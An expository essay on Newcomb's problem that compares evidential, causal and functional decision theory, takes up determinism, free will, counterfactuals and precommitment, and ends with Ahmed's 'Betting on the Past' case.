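# Who makes the decision when a choice is predicted: the agent, its copy, or the program they share

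## Newcomb's problem and the question of who decides

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choice is rational given what a person believes and wants. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and guessed what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box; otherwise he left it empty. She knows all this except what he guessed, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

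William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought of the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A 1973 column in *Scientific American* brought it to a wider public and drew so many letters that Nozick agreed to read them and respond. His response appeared the next year in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to solve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; most of the others thought the set-up impossible. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, by contrast, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, the choice that, by their own account,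 will almost certainly leave them with $1,000.

### Two ways to do the sum

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for players who take one box and players who take two. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that, once done, would be the best news. Its formula weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction given the act:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

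V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At 90% accuracy this gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. One box has the higher expected payoff whenever R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. The predictor therefore need only be slightly better than a coin toss. As Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, this cutoff depends on the ratio of the two sums, and would be only 0.55 even if the large prize were just ten times the small one. Nozick doubted that people would follow the arithmetic at such low accuracies, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 0.6. Neal, a statistician who favours two boxes in such cases, thinks that many people would still take one.

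Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. The player's act has no effect on what the predictor did earlier, so the probability that the million is there is a single number, p, whichever act she is considering:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. A more accurate predictor may change her estimate of p but not this difference, so CDT favours taking both boxes at any accuracy.

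The dominance argument reaches the same result without probabilities:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes (the lower row) pays $1,000 more. One of the columns already describes the facts, and whichever one it is, the player does better by taking both boxes.

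Many of the readers whose letters Nozick answered objected that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the act gives no evidence about which state is the actual one. Nozick had already described and rejected that position in his original essay, using the example of a man who knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who was healthy. The gene for the disease also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because who his father was does not depend on his career. In Nozick's view, dominance can be set aside only if the act influences the state, and a probabilistic link between them is not enough.

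He also cautioned, as two-boxers sometimes forget, that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. These two cases differ in such a way, because the man's career is a symptom of a gene, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem tracks the player's choice itself.

The EDT result also depends on how little the player knows about herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that her beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction, and that once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT would then favour taking both boxes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the main doubt about this argument, that a player may know her beliefs and desires fully and still not know what choice they will lead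 to. Neal deals with this by stipulating that in a proper Newcomb problem, nothing the player knows while deliberating should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can taunt two-boxers by asking why, if two-boxing is the clever choice, two-boxers go home with a thousand while one-boxers almost always go home with a million. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gave what has become the usual reply, that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It was already absent when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to choose irrationally. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational act causes the money to be there.

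Lewis did not think this reply should convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can ensure that rational people end up poor, and found that one-boxers need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for whoever he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. The announcement makes that choice strong evidence of getting the million, and so makes it rational by those standards. The same choice would have to be both rational and irrational, so no predictor can keep such a promise. A follower of CDT can knowingly enter a situation that punishes her kind of rationality, whereas a follower of EDT can be punished for hers only by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* defends much the same verdict.

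Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), presents a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but yesterday an observer looked at the player's eyes and put the million in the opaque box if they seemed blue. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month grows far richer than a green-eyed player who takes both. She leaves $1,000 behind each time, so her wealth comes from her opportunities rather than her judgment. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property get a chance at the million and people without it rarely do, which would explain the gap in wealth without assuming that one-boxers are more rational. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, offers two-boxers the related idea that the sign of a rational choice is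 how much wealth it creates, rather than how much the chooser ends up with.

Bluecomb shows that wealth alone is weak evidence of good judgment. It is less clear that the neural property resembles eye colour. Eye colour plays no part in how a person reasons about the boxes, but a property that lets a predictor foresee the outcome of her reasoning might either happen to accompany that reasoning or be an earlier stage of it. If it is an earlier stage, it seems odd to call it luck. Choosing between these possibilities requires a view about where the player's decision takes place, which leads into an older argument about freedom.

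### Determinism and free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. If determinism is true, the state of the whole world in 1900, together with the laws, already guaranteed that he would go. This is a stronger claim than saying that his thirst and the game caused him to go, which sounds harmless because those look like his own reasons.

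Determinism is different from predictability. A deterministic world can contain chaotic processes that no one in it could forecast, and people can be predictable even in a world with some chance. Newcomb's problem requires only that people be predictable. Neal describes predictors who sort players into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and bet on whichever choice has been more common in that category. Groups differ in nearly everything, so some such scheme could plausibly exceed an accuracy of 0.5005 without assuming determinism. Determinism makes the problem sharper, because then the prediction and the choice both follow from a state of the world that existed before the player did.

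Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if the past determined it. In the classical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces to Hobbes and Hume, freedom is the ability to do what you want with nothing preventing you. On this view, Ted went freely because he wanted a beer and no one stopped him, even if the state of the world in 1900 determined that he would go.

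Libertarians about free will (the word has nothing to do with politics here) also require that several alternatives be open to a free agent and that she settle which of them happens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* (2000) describes the view. A voter is free in this sense only if she could vote for either candidate given exactly the same past. Nozick pointed out in his response to the letters that freedom must require more than the absence of a cause, since a person would hardly be responsible for an act that nothing caused.

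Some people deny free will altogether. Isaac Asimov, one of Nozick's correspondents, described himself as a determinist and wrote that any human being would prefer free will "if such a thing could exist". He would take both boxes, expecting to lose the million, as a futile gesture in support of free will.

### The option not taken

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something happened, whether or not it does, such as "if Ted had stayed on the couch, he would have seen the kick-off". Every theory of choice needs counterfactuals or a substitute for them, because the player will take only one option and has to judge it by comparing it with another she doesn't take.

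According to Lewis, one-boxers reason with plain conditionals: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. Two-boxers reason with counterfactuals: if I took only one box, I would have a thousand dollars less than I will have after taking both. Plain conditionals do not entirely avoid the difficulty of evaluating an option the player will reject. EDT calculates the probability of a state given an act by dividing the probability of both together by the probability of the act. If the player is already certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of taking one is zero, and the formula for one box divides by zero. To use the formula, she has to treat taking one box as something she might still do.

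The standard way to evaluate a counterfactual is to take the possible world most like ours in which the "if" part is true and check whether the rest is true there. The result depends on which facts are held fixed. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, would hold fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a list of equations, one for each variable. To find out what one-boxing would bring, he replaces the equation that produces the player's choice with "one box" and leaves the other equations alone. On either approach, the contents of the opaque box are the same whatever the player chooses, so two-boxing is worth an extra $1,000. If someone instead reasons backwards from the act to its causes ("if I took one box, the predictor would have seen it coming"), whether the box contains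 the million varies with the choice. Lewis ruled out such "back-tracking" counterfactuals. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that a two-boxer needs a counterfactual even to describe her aim, which is to get more than she would if she were to take one box.

Determinism makes it a problem to hold everything before the player's choice fixed while varying the choice itself. If the past and the laws of nature determine what she chooses, then any world in which she chooses differently has a different past or different laws.

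A true counterfactual also does not show that an option was open. The encyclopedia entry on compatibilism describes Danielle, whose psychological condition makes her unable to want to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. It is true that she would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have done so because she could not have wanted to.

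These arguments involve two kinds of copy of the player. A simulated copy is one that the predictor actually runs to see what the player will do, and its choice helps determine what goes into the box. A counterfactual copy is the player as she would be in a situation that does not occur, such as the version of a committed two-boxer who takes one box. No one has to run this copy, and it causes nothing. A predictor who relies on blood pressure and schooling makes no simulated copy, but the player still considers a counterfactual copy when she asks what the other choice would have brought her.

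### Who decides?

If the player in the room makes the decision when she weighs up the boxes, she starts deciding after the predictor has finished. Whether the million is there is then outside her control, so she should take the extra thousand.

Another possibility is that the player's earlier character decides. Neal attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, on which thinking about the boxes only reveals an attitude the player already had, so that in effect she decided before the predictor guessed. Her decision could then help cause the prediction, and a calculation of effects would favour taking one box. Neal objects that people do reconsider, and sometimes reach views very different from the ones they started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of CDT can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting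 the predictor, but still insist that the act itself is irrational when the time comes.

If the predictor works by simulation, the simulated copy of the player also makes a choice, and a player who cannot tell whether she is that copy may have a causal reason to take one box. Alternatively, the decision may belong to a procedure that the player shares with the predictor's model of her. Functional decision theory (FDT) is based on this idea. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting the output of that procedure wherever someone runs or models it, so she should also take one box.

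Sjölander's model measures how much this matters. He adds a variable for the decision theory that a player follows and asks how average winnings would change if someone could set it for the whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Assuming that players have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to favour one box, CDT earns more only if Δ is smaller than 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.001. If the predictor looks only at traits like age and schooling, which a change of decision theory wouldn't affect, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the predictor can detect the player's way of deciding, even faintly, Δ will probably exceed 0.001 and EDT does better. A two-boxer can fairly reply that this compares ways of deciding that someone installs before the prediction, and that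 no player can install one once the boxes are full. That reply is good if the decision is something she does in the room, but much weaker if the decision is the way of choosing that she brought in with her, since that is what the predictor was examining.

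## Whether a person whose choice has been predicted still chooses

A player on her way to the boxes hears that the predictor has been right 99 times out of 100. One-boxers and two-boxers will both advise her, but advice helps her only if she can still choose either option. Perhaps she can't if the predictor already knows what she will do.

Mackie made a version of this complaint in 1977. As Neal reports, he thought the question of what to do was "idle" if the player's earlier character determines her choice, though he was less firm about cases where character does not fully determine it. Nina Panickssery's *Decision theory when you can't make decisions* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, puts the complaint more bluntly.

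### The argument that nothing is left to choose

Panickssery argues that a player with free will should take both boxes, by the usual dominance argument, since she can always trick a predictor who expected her to take one. A player without free will, on this view, has nothing to decide, because she is already either a one-boxer or a two-boxer. Asking what she should do is like asking what an already wired circuit should output, and she can only hope to turn out a one-boxer. In the comments on the post, Panickssery adds that a player who doesn't know whether she is free should take both boxes, because her reasoning matters only if she is.

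Panickssery argues that you lack free will over an action if someone can predict it better than chance however hard you try to prevent that. Being predictable is not enough to make you unfree. If a friend predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow and you do, you may still have got up freely, since you weren't trying to prove the friend wrong. But suppose Panickssery bets you $100,000 that she can predict a day ahead which side of the bed you will get out of, every day for a month, with more than 75% accuracy. If you lose with that much money at stake, she concludes, you were not choosing the side freely.

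The bet may not test freedom. Someone who tossed a coin every morning to pick a side would lose it in only about one thirty-day month in 380. The loser lacks a source of randomness, and a person who leaves her mornings to a coin hasn't clearly gained control over them. The rule also has an odd result for Newcomb's problem. A player who wants to take one box has no wish to prove the predictor wrong, because she profits from his being right. Correctly predicting her choice is therefore no more evidence that she is unfree than correctly predicting that you will get out of bed. Only a player who wants both boxes has a motive to fool him. One commenter complained that the rule depends heavily on the word "try", which seems right. A coin would not help a player in Newcomb's problem anyway, because Newcomb specified, according to LessWrong's reference page *Newcomb's Problem*, that the predictor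 would leave the opaque box empty for anyone who tried to decide by tossing one.

Panickssery's other example clarifies what sort of freedom she means. An algorithm watches people for many years and sorts them, very accurately, into groups of "cooperators" and groups of "defectors". Each group then plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone is tempted to defect but all do badly if everyone defects. The members choose without talking to one another. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the others get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

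A member of a cooperators' group doubles her money by defecting, and a member of a defectors' group gets nothing either way, so a player who considers only the effects of her act will defect. But cooperators go home with $100 each and defectors with nothing, which makes it look better to be a cooperator. Panickssery replies that a free person could behave like a cooperator for years and switch at the last minute. If the algorithm would have predicted the switch, she argues, then people cannot change what type of person they are in the moment, and so they have no free choice.

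Freedom in this sense is the ability to make a choice that nobody could have foreseen from one's past. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, agree that Newcomb's problem leaves no room for it. They write that if a free decision has to be completely independent of every earlier event, the problem is incoherent or requires a supernatural predictor. But this is a demanding standard for freedom. Even a libertarian about free will can accept that a voter chooses freely when her friends nearly always predict her vote correctly.

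### A choice in a scripted world

Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, uses a virtual world to answer the worry that determinism leaves the player with no choice. A computer program specifies how the world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so everything in it is determined. An agent in this world has some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It puts a positive value on fruit and a negative value on falling, so it moves right.

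Drescher thinks that choosing is just a computation that selects an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. The computation still takes place even though the program already fixes its result, in the same way that a computer still adds up a list of numbers even though the numbers already fix the total.

Deliberation still has a purpose when its result is fixed, because it is one of the events in the script and the move to the right follows from it. The agent never goes over the cliff because it reasons about what would happen if it did. A fatalist agent, which did nothing in particular because it believed nothing could change, would achieve less of what it wanted. Someone designing agents to reach their goals would therefore build them to choose, and Drescher expects that natural selection would also produce agents that choose, in a virtual world large enough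 to support it.

Panickssery's wired circuit is different, at least if it is simple, because it does not compare two outputs and their consequences. One of her commenters offered an analogy with calculators. Calculators everywhere show 83 when someone enters 71 + 12, although they do not communicate, because arithmetic determines the answer. Anyone who wants to predict the display has to get the sum right. The commenter argued that a player's way of deciding likewise determines what she does, and the predictor has to conform to it. Panickssery answered that it would be meaningless to discuss whether the calculator should print 83 or 84. She is right about calculators, which do not weigh outcomes either. The analogy supports the claim that a fixed result can depend on the process that produces it, but that process is a choice only if it weighs one outcome against another, as Drescher's agent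 does.

The commenter, who held that the chooser is an algorithm, then asked about a person uploaded to a data centre and run as a program. The program and its input would together determine what she did, but she would still have to think the matter through to reach a decision. Panickssery allowed that this might be a reasonable notion of choice, but said that decision theory needs a different one, in which the player could, logically and physically, take another option until she decides. Drescher's agent counts against that requirement, because it uses its comparison of fruit and cliff to get what it wants, even though it could not have gone left given the same program.

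The scripted world does not show which boxes to take, because the agent's move there causes the fruit and the falling, whereas the player's move does not cause the million. Drescher defends one-boxing, partly with an example about raising his hand, but a compatibilist need not agree. Neal, who also uses "free" in an ordinary sense that does not require indeterminism, favours taking both boxes whenever the predictor relies on statistical patterns. So nobody has to accept Panickssery's pairing of free will with two-boxing.

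### What happens if the predictor tells her

A player who knows the prediction can defy it. The same commenter pointed out that if someone tells her that her decision will be 5, she can choose 6 on purpose, however authoritative the source. Viger and colleagues call a player who always does this a "defier", and a predictor who reveals his guesses could not be right about her 99% of the time. Drescher sees this as a reason that the box has to be opaque. It keeps the result of the predictor's simulation from the player, so the simulation does not have to predict how its own result would affect her.

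A deterministic machine can also falsify any prediction announced to it. If a program reads a number and prints the next one up, nobody can truthfully tell it what it is about to print. An observer who knows which number someone else will enter can still privately predict the output perfectly. The player's ability to defy an announced prediction therefore shows that the prediction does not force her to fulfil it, but not that her choice is undetermined.

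Most people would not particularly want to defy a prediction. A comment on *Does dissolving Newcomb's paradox matter* (2025), a reply to Panickssery's post, describes a player who hears the prediction, trusts it, and skips weighing costs and benefits because she will almost certainly end up making the predicted choice. But if she would go along with whatever the predictor announced, he could truthfully announce either choice. She would then learn nothing from his announcement about which choice was better, and she would have given up the only process by which she might have found out.

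### A decision made before the prediction

In the discussion so far, the player decides in front of the boxes. Philosophers who place the decision before the prediction have to answer Neal's objection that people reconsider. In his statement of the problem, players get ample time to reconsider after the boxes are filled, with paper and pencil if they like.

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to find the usual reply to "why ain'cha rich?" self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that even a follower of CDT should take one box. His argument draws on Kavka's (1983) toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A device reads your brain to check your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you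 will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

Spohn's solution is to decide tonight to drink, where deciding includes refusing to reconsider. That decision causes both the reading on the device and the drinking the next day. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, deciding to drink is rational under a theory that counts only effects.

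Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the player's decision as a common cause of the prediction and the act. No influence runs backwards in time, and deciding on one box causes the million to be put there. But the player may not have heard of the boxes until after the predictor had finished. Spohn suggests that she was committed all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

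The comparison with polar bears does not fit Newcomb's problem, because people change their minds about Newcomb's problem in a way they don't about polar bears. Spohn changed sides after some thirty years, and he notes that Richard Jeffrey, whose theory became known as EDT, changed his mind several times. Spohn's strong sense of deciding makes the difficulty worse, because a player still weighing arguments in front of the boxes has plainly not refused to reconsider. The scientist in the toxin puzzle also asks for an early decision, which nobody asks of a Newcomb player.

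Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as an extended process, like a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball's flight, because the ball has already left the club. Instructors still insist on it, because a swing that is going to stop short is already a poor swing when it meets the ball. They imagine a golfer with a strained shoulder who decides to stop her swing once the ball is in the air, since the follow-through can no longer help, and who then hits one bad shot after another. They think a two-boxer makes the same mistake. Her psychology causes both the prediction and her choice, so the interview with the predictor and the choice of boxes are parts of a single process, and she goes wrong by considering only the last part.

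The player may waver as much as she likes after the interview, because her wavering and its outcome have causes that the predictor can detect. She might convince herself that she will take one box, then reason at the last moment that she must have convinced the predictor too, and take both. Viger and colleagues expect a predictor with such a record to have foreseen this. They also conclude, sensibly, that if the player falls ill and a friend whom nobody interviewed takes her place, the friend should take both boxes.

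However, the golfer hits badly because she makes her plan before she strikes the ball. If a sudden pain stopped her just after a clean strike, the ball would fly just as far. The comparison therefore fits a change of mind whose causes were already present during the interview, but not one with a new cause, such as an argument the player first hears in the corridor. To foresee that change, the predictor would have to study the corridor as well as the player, and the common cause would no longer be her psychological make-up. Viger and colleagues also argue that if a committed one-boxer switched at the last instant, her choice would clash with her psychological history and so be irrational. But people often change their minds for good reasons, and a lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes also acts consistently with her history.

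### Deciding as finding out

*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), another forum post, treats deciding as learning which possible world is the actual one, without appealing to an earlier decision. With a perfect predictor, there is a possible world in which the player takes one box and finds the million and one in which she takes both and does not, but none in which she takes both and finds it. The post compares her to a car passenger who watches the landscape appear, often guesses correctly what is coming, and mistakes this for driving. To analyse a decision problem, one lists the possible worlds, works out the value and probability of each, and sees which kind of agent does best.

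One reader objected that people really do steer, as do cats, dogs and driverless cars. The simile also fails because a passenger will pass the same hills whatever she thinks about them, whereas which world the player lives in depends on how she thinks about the boxes. Her second thoughts are among the causes of what she does, not corrections to a faulty observation of something already out there. It is also hard to see how a ranking of worlds could guide someone who can only wait to learn which one is hers. The post's author sees the irony in recommending the view because it leads to better decisions. A weaker claim seems right: the player, like Drescher's agent, does not know what she will do until she has finished deliberating.

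Spohn has long held that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended the same principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In an undated talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn argues for it mainly on the ground that these probabilities are unnecessary. Anyone who deliberates has to suppose that she can take each of her options. She then evaluates them, and no rule for doing so, not even EDT's, uses the probability that she will take a given one. Once she has found the best option, she can easily predict that she will take it, but this prediction follows from her decision and contributes nothing to it. The principle applies only to the acts she is now deciding between, so she can still assign probabilities to what she will do next year.

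Spohn infers that an act has no causes in the agent's own model of her decision. An observer may still find causes for it, perhaps even causes that determine it. He calls himself an unusual kind of compatibilist, because he reconciles freedom with determinism by distinguishing the point of view of someone who has to act from that of someone who only describes. A critic might object that the observer has the complete causal model and the agent has only a copy with some of the arrows deleted. Spohn replies that observers cannot fully explain what people do without an idea of what it would be rational for them to do, and that observers have to take up the agent's point of view to work that out.

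Reconsideration isn't a problem for this account, because a player who reopens the question treats both options as available again and has no use for a forecast of her own choice. But the account doesn't support one-boxing. If her act has no causes in her model, it can be evidence only about its own effects, which is why Spohn regards the principle as the basis of CDT. He reaches one-boxing only by adding the decision itself to the model and dating it before the prediction, which brings back the problem with reconsideration.

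### Independent and contingent free choice

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "free". *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019), a paper mostly about quantum physics, distinguishes two senses of it. Theorists in that field commonly assume that an experimenter's choice of what to measure is independent of everything it could not have caused, which Fourny calls independent free choice. In Newcomb's problem, this means that the past would have been the same whatever the player chose. Contingent free choice requires only a possible world in which she chooses otherwise, and the past may be different in that world. Fourny's analysis of Newcomb's problem combines contingent free choice with a predictor who is right in every possible world.

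Let A₁ and A₂ stand for taking one box and taking both, let P₁ and P₂ stand for the matching predictions, and read "A > P" as "if A were so, P would be so". Suppose that the player takes one box and that the predictor foresaw it, so that A₁ and P₁ are both true. The two senses of freedom then disagree about what would have happened if she had taken both:

Independent free choice: A₂ > P₁, so she would have had $1,001,000.

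Contingent free choice: A₂ > P₂, so she would have had $1,000.

Fourny considers two-boxers and one-boxers equally rational, since both choose whatever pays more according to their own counterfactuals. He does not regard Newcomb's problem as a paradox.

The distinction exposes a gap in Panickssery's argument. She shows at most that an accurate predictor leaves the player without independent free choice, but concludes that the player has no choice at all. We can't tell which sense applies from the player's ability to change her mind, because she can do so under both. If she has independent free choice, changing her mind leaves the prediction as it was, whereas if she has contingent free choice, the nearest world in which she changes her mind is one in which the predictor foresaw it. We can't tell from the predictor's record either, even if it is right a thousand times out of a thousand, as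 Fourny imagines. The record covers only choices that people actually made, and the two senses differ only over choices that they did not make.

### Committing in advance

People often reconcile the two answers by assigning them to different times, as defenders of CDT do when they approve of a disposition to one-box but not of the act. Panickssery cites Basil Halperin, who regards Newcomb's problem as a standard case of time inconsistency, in which what a person wants at the moment of choice differs from what she would have wanted beforehand. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a related argument from the one-boxers in his undergraduate class, few of whom followed EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz finds this most convincing if the player knows in advance that she will face the problem.

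Panickssery agrees that players should commit if they can, but doubts that many can. Saying "I pre-commit" does not bind anyone, and a player who has really cut off the option of taking both boxes has no choice left to make when she reaches them. *Does dissolving Newcomb's paradox matter* largely accepts this. It argues that a perfect predictor leaves the player without a choice in the moment, in the sense relevant to decision theory, but that she has an earlier choice about what kind of agent to be, and that decision theory should study that earlier choice. In a comment, Panickssery welcomed the distinction and complained that people on the forum often switch confusingly between the two.

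Precommitment gives the player no guidance once the boxes are full. Either she has already bound herself and doesn't need advice, or the advice comes too late, because the point of committing was to have the predictor notice and put the million in the box. Reconsidering also does the most damage at this stage, since she can drop an ordinary resolution to take one box when she sees the extra thousand, and a good predictor will allow for that.

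One of Panickssery's commenters suggested a principle that does apply at the moment of choice. The player should act as if she had made every commitment she ought to have made, even if she never had the chance to make it. She could adopt this principle on the spot, but the case for committing early does not support it, because that case relied on effects her act can no longer have. Panickssery asks how someone who was not already this kind of agent could become one after the prediction. Drescher would presumably answer that she does not need to become a different kind of agent, because the predictor simulated the deliberation she is going through now. That gives her a reason to take one box only if the prediction would be different if she chose differently. Drescher thinks it would, but he acknowledges that a fully convincing case would need a theory of what "would be" means for someone making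 a choice, and that his talk does not provide one.

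## A bet on the distant past

Drescher's case for one-boxing depends on what would have been true if the player had chosen differently, and he illustrates that question with an example that has no predictor. He assumes that the universe is deterministic and defines a predicate that applies to its total state at a given moment. The predicate is true of a state if and only if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the predicate to have been true of the universe a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now, or lower it if he wants the predicate to have been false.

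Drescher argues that a person has as much choice about the ancient predicate as about raising his hand, because the predicate is true if and only if he raises it. Drescher does not think that raising the hand changes or affects the past. But someone who wanted the predicate to be true and kept his hand down because nobody can change the past would be giving up something he wanted for no reason. Drescher sees the same relation in Newcomb's problem. A player takes one box only if her earlier state led her to do so, and the predictor examined that state before filling the box.

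Few people have firm views about how to act on such a whim. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed attached a bet to a similar predicate and used the result against CDT. The case is known as "Betting on the Past", its name in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

### Suzie's two bets

Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket that states a proposition, P. Suzie must choose between two bets that P is true. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it, and she will certainly do one or the other.

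| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand now. Suzie is certain that determinism is true. She is also a compatibilist, so she thinks she is free to take either bet.

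She can work out in advance how each bet will end. If she lowers her hand, then the ancient state and the laws determined that she would, so P is true and Bet 2 pays her $1. If she raises it, they determined that she would raise it, so P is false and Bet 1 costs her $1. Nobody in her position ever wins or loses $10, so EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1. A bookmaker could take a dollar from her each time she raised her hand.

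Ahmed reports that everyone he asked about the case, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them insisted that their theory did not really recommend Bet 1.

### Why CDT favours the losing bet

On the usual understanding of CDT, it does recommend Bet 1. Ahmed words P so that its truth depends only on how the world was in 10 million BC. Even when we consider some other possible world, we check P by taking that world's state on the ancient date and applying our laws to it. Nothing Suzie does now affects what happened then. The probability of P is therefore a single number, p, whichever bet she is considering, just as the probability of the million was in Newcomb's problem:

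U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of p. Dominance gives the same result, since Bet 1 pays $9 more in each column of the table.

Knowing what she is likely to do does not stop Suzie from choosing Bet 1. If she becomes almost certain that she will take Bet 2, then p is close to 1, and she calculates that switching would bring her $10 instead of $1. If she becomes almost certain that she will take Bet 1, then p is close to 0. She expects to lose $1, but she accepts the loss without regret because she calculates that she would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2.

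McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes a version with a single bet, which you can accept or decline. If you accept, you win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept, and lose $1 if they do not. A determinist who accepts is therefore certain to win. By the causal sum, however, accepting is worth 2p − 1 dollars, where p is your probability that the past and the laws determine that you accept, and declining is worth nothing. Someone who expects to decline will have a low p, which gives her a reason to decline.

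Bet 1 could pay $10 only if P were true and Suzie's hand went up anyway. Her hand would have to go up after a state of the world that, by the actual laws, leads to it going down. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting a dollar, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will be broken, while taking Bet 2 amounts to betting that they will hold. Suzie is certain that they will hold.

Ahmed thinks the right way to choose is to delete the two impossible outcomes from the table, which leaves a loss of $1 against a gain of $1. But he thinks a follower of CDT cannot choose this way. She has to compare what would happen if she took each bet, and since she will take only one, one of those outcomes won't happen. She doesn't know which, so she has to give some weight to all four outcomes.

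The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor who cannot be wrong, and plenty of philosophers take both boxes even then. Ahmed answers that his case convinces more people, though he allows that this may not make the charge against CDT any fairer. He also thinks his case is harder to dismiss, because many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas only what Richard Jeffrey called a "space cadet" would seriously believe in an infallible predictor.

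A defender of CDT might blame determinism instead, and say that Suzie has no real choice if the past settles what she does. Ahmed replies with a version in which the laws are chancy and the ancient state is only an 80% reliable sign of which bet she takes. Bet 1 pays $3 if the proposition on the slip is true and costs $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if it is true and costs $3 if it is false. Bet 1 wins one time in five, for an average loss of 20 cents, and Bet 2 wins four times in five, for an average gain of 20 cents. CDT still ranks Bet 1 ahead by $2. To avoid this result too, a defender of CDT would have to say that evidence for laws of this kind is evidence that CDT does not apply to people.

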